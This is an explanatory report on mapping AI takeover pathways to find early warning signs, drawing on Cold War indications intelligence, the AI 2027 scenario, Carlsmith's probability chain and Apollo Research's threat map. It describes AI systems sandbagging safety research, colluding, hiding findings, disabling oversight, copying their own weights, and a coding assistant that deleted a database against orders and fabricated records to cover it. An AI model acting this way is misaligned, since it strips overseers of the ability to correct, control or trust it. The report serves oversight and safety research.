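# Specifying AI takeover pathways to find early warning signs

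## What takeover pathways and warning signs are

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power over human affairs and people cannot take it back. Warning signs usually come from past cases. Doctors know how measles begins, for example, because they have seen many children develop it. No AI takeover has ever happened, so its warning signs have to come from an account of how one would happen. If a takeover followed that course, certain things would have to happen first, and someone in the right position could observe them.

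A pathway is an account of how AI could take over, written as an ordered chain of steps from the present to takeover. Each step is specific enough that an observer could tell whether it has happened.

### The basic terms

Imagine a company that gives AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, the job of running its data centres. One pathway from there might go like this:

1. Agents make most of the changes to the company's computers.
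2. Staff no longer read those changes, and other AI systems review them.
3. Staff order an agent to stop, and it goes on working.
4. Copies of the agent turn up on machines the company does not own, and nobody manages to remove them all.
5. Governments and banks find that they cannot run payments or power supplies against the agents' resistance, and that they have no way to change this.

Each step describes what an outside observer would see. It leaves out how an agent would bring the step about, which the observer doesn't need to know.

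A scenario is one version of a pathway, with specific actors, dates and circumstances. For example, in March 2029 the night shift at a hosting firm in Rotterdam might notice on Thursday that an agent it stopped on Tuesday is still issuing orders. Setting the same events in Osaka in 2031 would change the scenario but not the pathway. A threat model has less detail and states what could cause a harm, by what means and under what conditions. In this example, the cause is an agent whose goals conflict with its owner's, the means are hiding its work and copying itself, and the conditions are that the company gives it wide permissions and nobody checks on it. A threat model helps people decide what to guard, but it doesn't have to put events in order, so they may not be able to use it to judge how far a takeover has progressed.

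Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. In the example, it has clearly set in by the fourth step, and events could stop there. If the copies only moved files around on other people's machines, they would be beyond anyone's control but have no power over anyone. Loss of control is therefore broader than takeover, and it need not involve an AI system that seeks power.

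Published definitions of loss of control vary in strictness. The strictest is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, requires only that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. It also summarises a US Senate bill of September 2025 with a still looser definition, under which a system that behaves contrary to human instruction may qualify.

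Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, against repeated instructions, and then made up more than 4,000 user records to hide the gap. People found out and contained the damage. On a plain reading of the bill's wording, this was a loss of control, but it was not one under the other two definitions because people could still put things right.

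### Losing control and giving it away

In active loss of control, an AI system undermines human control, for instance by switching off a monitor or concealing what it has done. In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising any real oversight, even if no AI system resists them. When this happens across a society, it is often called gradual disempowerment.

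Tkeshelashvili and colleagues illustrate both processes with the Soviet Union. Citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to the party, while the system developed behaviours that none of its creators or participants fully controlled. The comparison is loose, but it shows that the two processes can run side by side. Both also occur in the data-centre example, where the first two steps are passive (staff hand over the work, then stop reading it) and the agent resists only at the third. Someone who watched only the agent's behaviour would miss the first two steps.

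Bengio and colleagues focus on active loss of control and cover the passive kind in a footnote. They say active loss of control requires AI systems that have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. That opportunity depends on the importance of what the system is connected to, the channels through which it can act, and the permissions people have given it. A customer-service chatbot has few opportunities to cause harm, however capable it is. They list seven relevant capabilities but don't claim the list is complete.

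| Capability | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting autonomously: making and carrying out plans, delegating, using tools, reaching goals despite obstacles |
| Deception | Behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the system itself |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
| Situational awareness | Obtaining and using information about itself, how people can modify it and where it is running, such as whether it is in a test |
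| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring or disabling it |
| Persuasion | Convincing people to do or believe something |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Making or maintaining copies or variants of itself |

All seven definitions describe a system's observable behaviour and assume nothing about consciousness, which makes them useful for monitoring. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough, and at what level. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what testers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that such behaviour was rudimentary and that models showing it typically failed in basic ways or got caught.

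### Indications and warning

Intelligence officers in the late 1940s had a similar problem. They feared that the Soviet Union would attack without declaring war, as Japan had at Pearl Harbor, and they had never seen it attack the West. So they listed what an enemy would have to do before attacking, and watched for those things. This practice is called indications and warning.

*The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a chapter of the history *The Next War*, traces the practice to 1948. In the weeks before the Berlin Blockade, British analysts gave their American colleagues a checklist for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany. The Americans seem to have drawn up a much longer list of 112 indicators, which the British cut to 81. By November 1950, Washington had a Watch Committee with a room staffed around the clock, and from 1954 it had a National Indications Center.

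The Center's list later had 123 entries. Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, a CIA article from the Cold War, give a sample that includes bombers moving to forward bases and Soviet scientists cancelling visits abroad. Patton, in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a 1959 CIA article, thought that embassy staff in Moscow might notice more ordinary signs, such as closed subway stations and fire engines missing from their usual places. *Watchman for All Seasons*, also from the CIA, describes an invented country packing up its art treasures and moving them out of town.

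People in the trade distinguished indicators from indications. An indicator is an observation, named in advance, that would suggest a pathway is under way. An indication is a documented case of someone observing an indicator. For example, "active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or surface vessels" was an indicator on the American list, and a Soviet TU-95's flight over the carrier *Constellation* one winter was an indication. A warning sign, in everyday language, is an indication that comes early enough to act on.

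The link between an indicator and the danger has become weaker over the years. Patton defined an indicator as a major action that the Soviets *must* take before they were ready for hostilities. Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, a textbook she first wrote for American analysts in the early 1970s, defined it as a step the adversary "should or may take". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply the method to AI with seven behavioural indicators, including deception and self-preservation, by which they mean behaviours that *could* signal progress towards loss of control. The absence of a step that an enemy must take before attacking is reassuring, provided the watchers would have seen it, but the absence of a step the enemy only may take proves fairly little.

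### What carries over to AI

Writing the list beforehand carries over easily, but deciding what to put on it is harder. Grabo describes analysts drawing on three sources: logic and long historical precedent, the military doctrine of the state in question, and that state's conduct in a recent war or crisis. She prized the last because no amount of theory could replace it. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, for instance, analysts refined their Soviet lists in several places.

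There is no past AI takeover attempt to study, and no written doctrine for how an AI would carry one out. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. Analysts therefore have to infer warning signs mainly by logic, with some help from experiments, so the signs they look for depend heavily on the pathway they specify.

Researchers have the advantage of being able to experiment on models. They can run the same crisis roughly a thousand times with a model, which no one could do with the Soviet high command. However, Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its good conduct in the laboratory is little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

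Warning of an AI takeover also differs from Cold War warning because it is unclear whether an adversary exists. The Soviet Union existed and had an army, and the open questions were whether and when it would attack. Patton wanted warning officers to assume, as a working hypothesis, that Moscow was looking for an opportune time, and to treat every military exercise as a possible deployment or rehearsal. He accepted that the assumption could legitimately be challenged in any given situation. An AI system, however, may do damage through error, and passive loss of control can happen without anyone preparing for it. An analyst who shares Patton's attitude will tend to see bugs as evidence of a plot, while one who doesn't may dismiss a real plot as error. No choice of indicators removes this difficulty, though a good choice would favour signs that are hard to explain by error.

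*The Origins of Indications Intelligence* recounts that soon after the Watch Committee got its new terms of reference in 1954, CIA officials pointed out that the committee also had to know what the United States and its allies were doing. Otherwise, it was bound to produce "false warning". Similarly, anyone who reads that a model disabled its monitor should ask what the testers had told it to do.

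### Lead time, false alarms and missed alarms

Lead time, the time between a warning sign and the point at which action no longer helps, can shrink. An American estimate from 1954, cited in *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, put the warning before a full-scale Soviet attack at between 30 days and six months if the Soviets mobilised first. The estimators expected that by 1957 there might be only a few hours of warning, or none beyond what radar could provide. Patton gave two reasons for the trend: less time passed between an enemy's decision and the attack, and there was less preparation to see. An attacker made of software would presumably leave even less time and show even less preparation, because it has no troops to move.

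The order of the steps is a poor guide to lead time. Patton sorted indicators into four stages, from long range to immediate, but Grabo records that most later lists dropped such divisions. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had deployed to the border over three months earlier, in early May. All the preparations for suppressing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took place within a few days.

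A false alarm is an alarm raised when no pathway is under way. A missed alarm is a failure to raise one in time when a pathway is under way. Using the same signs, a watcher who raises the alarm on weaker evidence will miss fewer pathways but raise more false alarms. Ambiguous signs make this tradeoff harder. Ramsey and Boerner noted that new Soviet cipher systems could be preparation for a surprise attack but, taken alone, could also have several other explanations. Watchers can miss a pathway even with a long list of signs. Grabo expected even a major crisis to show only a fairly small fraction of the listed actions, and the watchers to detect a smaller fraction of those. Grabo also thought some of the most important steps, especially those just before an attack, were unlikely to be discovered in time.

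People may also be unable to tell afterwards which kind of error they made. Grabo calls warning a hypothesis that people can confirm or refute only when it is too late. If a government acts on an alarm about AI and no takeover follows, the action may have prevented one, or the alarm may have been false.

A timely warning can also fail because nobody acts on it. Chinese forces first appeared in Korea around 26 October 1950 and launched their major offensive a month later, on 26 November. On 15 November, an American interagency committee gave what Grabo considers substantial warning, though it could have been louder and clearer. Nobody ordered the advancing American and allied troops to halt, and nobody prepared defences. Grabo concludes that warning does not exist until it reaches the policymaker, and that it has failed if no action follows.

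### The position in late 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down. He warned that without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting as a swarm could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months. Veiga (2026) reported the remark for the Associated Press in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. This is one executive's conditional forecast, and Veiga found no consensus on how likely such catastrophes are. But if the forecast is roughly right, the lead time is already short.

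In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reported that behaviours which undermine control had become a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and called them early warnings for loss of control. We need a detailed pathway to judge how early these warnings are and what to expect next. Such pathways are scarce. In February, Bengio and colleagues had listed the lack of detailed threat modelling among the key gaps in the evidence.

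## Writing a takeover as a dated story

The most direct way to specify a pathway is to write it as a story with dates. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published a long example called *AI 2027* in April 2025. It begins with the clumsy AI agents of mid-2025 and, in one of its two versions, ends with AI killing nearly everyone in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging.

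### How the authors built *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project started from the present and wrote the first period, up to mid-2025. The team then asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and the one they reached was the takeover. They added the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same start, and found it harder to write because they already knew where the story had to finish.

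AI 2027 based its forecasts through the end of 2026 mostly on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. One trend was the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR, a research group that tests AI models, had found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. AI 2027 estimated that if the doubling kept speeding up, AI could complete coding tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability, by March 2027.

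Simple trend lines stop working once AI speeds up AI research, because each new system changes how soon the next one arrives. *AI 2027* accounts for this with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company using AI makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The scenario assumes that about half of ordinary AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which AI does not speed up. A multiplier of *m* therefore makes overall progress about (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast. A multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, which the scenario rounds to about five.

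| Date in the story | Leading system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

*AI 2027* dates each milestone by estimating how long people would need to reach it without AI's help, then shortening that time to allow for the help. If AI makes progress 25 times as fast, a step that would take people four years takes about two months. This is why the end of the story moves so fast. AI overtakes the best human coders in March 2027 and is much better than the best people at every mental task by December.

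Trends can't show what a president would do about any of this, so the authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each player takes a role and follows its incentives. Over 100 people gave feedback on the scenario. The exercise starts in April 2027 of the story. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page explains that this is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and that every run goes differently from there. The AI follows human intentions in some runs but not in others, and a few runs escalate to a world war. The takeover happens entirely after April 2027, so the authors have the least confidence in the part of the story that matters most for early warning.

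Kokotajlo, Lifland and their coauthors filled *AI 2027* with numbers because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, and because specific claims let people judge years later who was right. Other researchers have since checked the story against events and turned it into equations. Some details are much better supported than others, but readers have to check the notes to see which. The figure of 200,000 copies of Agent-3 comes from an estimate of the company's computing power and the share it would spend on running them. The type of contract between the company and the Pentagon is included only to make the story concrete, and Kokotajlo and Lifland admit in the notes that they are not at all confident in it.

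### The branch that ends in takeover

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. By February 2027, Chinese spies have stolen OpenBrain's AI system, Agent-2. Only 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 US officials are supposed to know what the system can do. Ten of those staff work on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

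Agent-3 arrives in March. Earlier models reasoned in English, but Agent-3 reasons largely in strings of numbers that people can't read. The safety team catches it flattering users, hiding failures and sometimes inventing data. These incidents become rarer with training, but the team can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. The president and his advisers see an early version in a briefing. Britain's AI testing institute doesn't get access, because OpenBrain promised it access before "deployment" and counts only external release as deployment. The public doesn't have access to Agent-2 or Agent-3.

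Over the summer, most of OpenBrain's staff stop being useful. When they suggest experiments, they learn that the AIs ran them three weeks ago. Managers rely more and more on Agent-3's strategic advice as its short-term record improves. Passive loss of control is beginning, though to people at the company it would look like a very productive summer. In July the public gets a cheaper, weaker version called Agent-3-mini, and companies nearly stop hiring new programmers. By August a few officials are drafting plans in case an AI goes rogue, and they agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

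In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and runs as 300,000 copies. OpenBrain trained it mostly by rewarding success at tasks and could check its honesty only in a narrow area, so it ends up with goals that conflict with the company's. Agent-4 does most of its assigned work but deliberately does badly on the small part of alignment research that might expose it. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

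The safety team notices two odd things:

- Adding random noise to Agent-4 *improves* its results on some alignment tasks, as one would expect if it had been putting effort into failing them.
- Probes, which are tools that read signals inside a model, indicate that it is thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated work.

Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and the probes are known for false alarms. The team writes a memo arguing that the findings together are cause for concern. At this point the public knows nothing about Agent-4.

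Agent-4 never tries to escape. Kokotajlo and Lifland think escape is possible but not the most likely course, because an AI gains more responsibility by behaving well and may get caught if it escapes. They also list reasons they could be wrong. If they are right, someone waiting for copies of an AI to turn up on outside machines, as in the earlier data-centre example, would wait too long.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The government sets up an Oversight Committee with OpenBrain. Its members hear the safety team's case, and they also hear that DeepCent is only two months behind. They vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away.

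Agent-5 follows in November. OpenBrain still has older AIs monitoring it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with it. Staff can read its code but can't understand it. Agent-5 arranges a stream of reassuring evidence for the committee. By December senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly, and most people with access use it for hours every day. The public sees a booming economy and excellent new apps. A few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power, but their evidence is circumstantial and nobody listens. The AI Futures Project calls December "probably the last month" in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

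In 2028 Agent-5 directs new robot factories and a military build-up. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a joint successor replaces them both, and in 2030 that successor kills nearly everyone. Only this last chapter is titled "Takeover", but by the earlier definition the takeover happened about two years before that.

The lead time is therefore short. The safety team has about three months between its memo and the end of December, and the public has about two. More than two years then pass in which diseases and poverty disappear and most people believe that researchers have solved alignment.

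### The branch in which the company slows down

The two branches share every event up to the committee's vote, including the memo, the leak and the Chinese competition. This time the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, a difference that two members changing their minds would explain. The warning sign at the fork is the evidence in the memo, and the branches diverge because people respond to it differently.

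OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, so that they have to write to each other in English, which weaker models can monitor. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. The versions can't coordinate their answers, and they contradict one another. The researchers work out that Agent-4 had mostly solved the problem of reading a model's internal workings and had hidden the solution. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

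In the takeover branch, nobody gets evidence this strong because nobody restricts Agent-4 and questions it. A company that wanted proof before slowing down would never have found it. The story is fiction, so it can't show how a real committee or AI would behave, but it suggests watching whether the developer responds to an alarm by restricting the suspect system and letting outsiders examine it. A drop in red flags after a quick fix would be much less reassuring, since that also happens in the takeover branch, where everyone dies.

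OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English and speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By April 2028 its successors are superintelligent and still follow human orders, but a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials is in charge. The AI Futures Project stresses that this ending is not a recommendation. In the ending's epilogue, quoted in *AI 202X*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the authors call their assumptions about alignment optimistic.

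In the notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland call it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case there would have been no memo, leak or vote.

### Looser stories and sets of stories

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, has told a takeover story with far fewer specifics, including no dates or named companies. He assumes that very powerful AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. The story begins with customer-service bots and ends with AI defeating humanity. He made it concrete so that readers could picture it, and he says this makes its details very unlikely to match the future.

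Karnofsky expects the process in his story to carry over: companies catch an AI misbehaving and train it to stop, and the AI learns to avoid getting caught. In the story, an employee shows a colleague a chart on which dangerous incidents have almost disappeared, and the colleague replies that the AIs may have become more patient. The chart would look the same whether the AIs had become safer or more patient. OpenBrain's safety team has the same problem with Agent-3 in *AI 2027*. The agreement between the two stories is weaker evidence than it seems, since Karnofsky was one of the reviewers of *AI 2027*. Because his story has no dates, it gives no estimate of lead time.

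*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios written as stories, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and in whether one dominant developer or many competing ones build the most advanced systems.

CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* explains how the team chose its stories. The team listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI, kept nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories with feedback from 20 experts.

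CFG deliberately gave the scenarios no probabilities. It also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse mattered more for policy, not because it considered these futures unlikely. The share of CFG's endings that go badly therefore doesn't show how likely a bad ending is. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also offers five scenarios, meant to help policymakers test their assumptions.

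A set of scenarios can show forks that outsiders could see. In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, AI progress stalls, and a leading company bets on one enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors leave and AI becomes an ordinary tool. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. Anyone following the industry would learn which had happened, whereas the vote in *AI 2027* takes place in a closed committee. In CFG's "Loss of Control" ending, outsiders could also see the computing power used for the largest training runs rise above its trend in 2031 and 2032, as AI systems try to consolidate power.

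### Using a story to test a plan

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks more people should write this kind of story, especially people with policies to propose. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks them to write a plausible story in which their proposal makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether everyone involved has already done whatever best serves their interests. Being unable to write such a story is a serious warning about the proposal, but writing one is only a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder needs to bid for a contract.

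One of their examples is legal liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. It is hard to see how this would help in September 2027 of the story, even though it sounds useful in the abstract. At that point, OpenBrain can either keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control, or shut it down and lose its lead to DeepCent. The authors accept that liability might help with other dangers, such as misuse.

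They found a gap in their own plan the same way. While drafting their next scenario, they had the United States and China agree to pause before either built a superhuman coder. Then they realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this changed their real policy priorities. Similarly, a warning sign that comes three months before the point of no return is little use if the response takes two years to build.

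The test also works on pathways. The data-centre example goes straight from copies on outside machines to banks that can't run payments. A list of steps can leave that gap, but someone writing it as a story would have to explain what the banks did in the meantime, since they would have strong reasons to disconnect the affected machines. The pathway ends there unless something stops them. If payments now depend on those machines, for example, that dependence is another sign to watch for.

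A reader of the post objected that leaders often act out of ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may mislead. Under the proposed method, a story can include irrational actors, but the writer should state the reasons for their actions.

The scenario they were drafting came out in July 2026 as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen describes the aim as spreading development over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would verify what they were doing.

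In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. Verification might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Semafor reported criticism from people who want faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Scenario scrutiny can't settle that dispute, because it tests whether a plan works in a given future, not how likely that future is.

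### What a story adds to a list

A list of indicators might include "the model's reasoning is no longer readable" and "the model sabotages safety research" as separate entries. In *AI 2027*, the first comes about six months before the second and makes it harder to detect. Someone who knows this order would treat the switch to unreadable reasoning as an early sign, and would expect other signs to be less reliable after it.

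A story also gives a rough estimate of lead time. AI 2027 says that AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes. If the same factor applied to the three months between the memo and the end of December, the safety team would have between 18 days and 15 months.

Writing a story also requires deciding who knows each fact. In *AI 2027*, only a handful of researchers have the important evidence at first, and the public learns of it only because one person leaks a memo. Outsiders could have learned from public signs that AI was improving quickly, but not that Agent-4 was working against its developer. To get that warning reliably, outsiders would need access to the company's internal test results, or staff would need a safe way to report them.

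The drawback of this detail is that the authors have to pick one version of everything. *AI 2027* has a single leading American company, which makes one committee's vote decisive. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the same group, the AI Futures Project, instead gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind. *AI 2027* also gives the takeover one main cause, an AI whose training gives it hostile goals, although Kokotajlo and Lifland think an AI like Agent-4 might well care about people to some extent. A story can't easily show this kind of doubt. As the AI Futures Project points out, it would be awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability", and writers may come to believe too firmly in the version they wrote down.

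When AI 2027 was published, its writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI that matches people at most mental work, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. Moving the whole story back five years would leave the order of the steps intact. Changing how the AI reasons would matter more. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, people will notice misaligned goals much more easily, and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

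## Breaking a pathway into steps and branches

To keep several versions of events open, an analyst can drop a story's characters and dates and keep only what has to happen, in what order, and where events could go differently. In August 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* described a "notable lack of concrete, step-by-step processes" linking present AI to catastrophe. There had been at least one well-known attempt to lay out such steps by then, although its steps are claims more than events.

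### A chain of claims and its arithmetic

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the case for worrying about AI takeover into six claims about the world by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave each claim a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six claims are true.

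| Claim, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier claims hold | Chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would, but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
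| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth claim is roughly what this report means by a takeover, and the sixth is a judgement about how bad it would be.

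A pathway can be unlikely even if every step in it looks likely. If each step has a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier steps happened, a five-step pathway has a probability of 0.33 and a ten-step pathway has a probability of 0.11.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps only works if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Take two steps from the data-centre example: an agent ignores an order to stop, and copies of it turn up on outside machines. Suppose each has a 10% chance when considered alone. Multiplying those figures gives 1%. But an agent that ignores orders is much more likely than other agents to have copied itself. If the chance of copies rises to 50% once an agent has ignored an order, the chance of both steps happening is 5%.

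Readers can also use a chain to update their estimate of the risk as its steps come true. Someone who thinks Carlsmith's first two claims already hold in late 2026 can drop them and multiply the other four, which gives about 10%. If the third claim also came true, the estimate would rise to 25%, and after the fourth it would be 38%. These figures are probably too low, because a claim that comes true early leaves more years for the rest. A step that few people expected is a much stronger warning than one that everybody expected. The third claim multiplies the total by two and a half, while the second, which Carlsmith already expected, barely changes it.

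The third claim is also the hardest to observe, because it compares how difficult two kinds of system are to build, and nobody could say exactly when it became true. *Threat Model Literature Review* lists related weaknesses in Carlsmith's argument: it doesn't explain how developers end up with such systems, and it is hard to draw concrete research questions from it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches his premises to somewhat different claims that researchers can compare with evidence. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, and testers can look for this knowledge.

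Carlsmith's fourth number, 65%, is partly an estimate that people will see warning signs and not do enough about them, because he expected a good number of "warning shots" before AI did damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. He put that damage at about six Hurricane Katrinas.

### When multiplying gives too low a number

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He had already discussed an objection to his method, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the total estimate. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will give a ten-step chain at most 35%, even if every step is practically guaranteed. People may also estimate a step without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened, which is the error in the data-centre calculation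 above.

Carlsmith answered that a shorter argument can hide necessary steps, and that some events do need many things to go a certain way. As a check, he restated his argument once with fewer premises and once in terms of things going well.

He fully accepted another part of the objection, that a catastrophe can happen even if one of the claims is false. For example, somebody might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. His figure is therefore a lower bound, and he would have added a percentage point or two for cases outside the chain. But he also thought the figure could be too high, because the whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions generally turn out wrong.

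An analyst can account for the missing cases by writing out the other routes and combining their probabilities. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that none succeeds is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. That leaves about a 27% chance that at least one succeeds, slightly less than the 30% total of the three chances because more than one route might succeed.

Routes to AI takeover are rarely independent. Suppose three routes all require an AI that secretly works against its developer, and there is a 20% chance that such an AI exists. If it does, each route independently has a 50% chance of succeeding, so each has a 10% chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds is 17.5%. It would be 27% if the routes were fully independent, but here all three fail in the 80% of cases where no such AI exists. An analyst needs to know which steps the routes share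 before combining their probabilities, and a diagram makes those steps much easier to see.

### A map with several branches

In June 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a diagram of this kind in *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development*. The paper deals with AI companies that use AI to do their own research. The danger is that a system whose goals conflict with its developer's helps to build the next system and passes those goals on.

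The map applies to an AI system that meets three conditions:

1. The developer uses it for AI research and development.
2. It is highly capable, enough to do at least part of that research and to take the actions on the map.
3. It is misaligned and has a tendency to scheme, which means taking covert actions in pursuit of goals its developer doesn't share.

Apollo Research drew the map from published threat scenarios and its own expertise, and offers it in compact and detailed views. An analyst watching for warning signs could use the compact view to judge how far events have gone and the detailed view to decide what to look for next.

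In the data-centre example, staff could be unable to shut the agents down because copies are running on machines that the company doesn't own, because the company would lose its customers within hours of a shutdown and nobody dares to order one, or because the reports that staff rely on are false and they see no reason to try. Any one of these is enough, so a map would show three branches leading to the same outcome. In the first branch, an agent must make copies and the copies must survive a search, so those steps form a chain. Analysts can estimate the probability of the outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the steps within each branch, then combining the results across branches.

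If the company searches outside machines and finds no copies, it has some evidence against one branch but none against the other two. Evidence that a shared condition doesn't hold would count against every branch, so Apollo Research's three conditions are the most valuable things to check. The first is public knowledge, since AI companies say they use AI extensively in their research, and some leaders talk of automating individual researchers by 2028. Tests can give some idea of the second. The third is the most in doubt, and a schemer by definition tries to hide it. Apollo Research thinks a developer could plausibly put a scheming system to work without knowing it.

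The current map assumes that the AI may make mistakes or be detected, so somebody could catch it partway. Apollo Research may drop this assumption as capabilities improve. A pathway would then have fewer visible steps, even if its boxes and arrows stayed the same.

Apollo Research also limited the map to "AI-executed pathways", in which an AI system carries out the actions without human involvement. The map would probably exclude the committee vote in *AI 2027* and the people who stop checking in passive loss of control.

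### Asking how control could fail

Safety engineers have a method that includes those people, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is based on System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a theory of accidents that the engineer Nancy Leveson set out in a 2012 book. In this theory, an accident happens when a system leaves its safe limits because whatever should have kept it within them has failed.

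The basic unit is a loop. A controller decides what to do and sends an order, the order changes the process under control, and the controller receives feedback on the result. A thermostat controls a boiler this way. If someone installs it above a radiator, the house may stay cold even though the thermostat, boiler and wiring all work. An analyst who only looked for broken parts would find nothing, but one who followed the loop would notice that the thermostat was getting misleading feedback.

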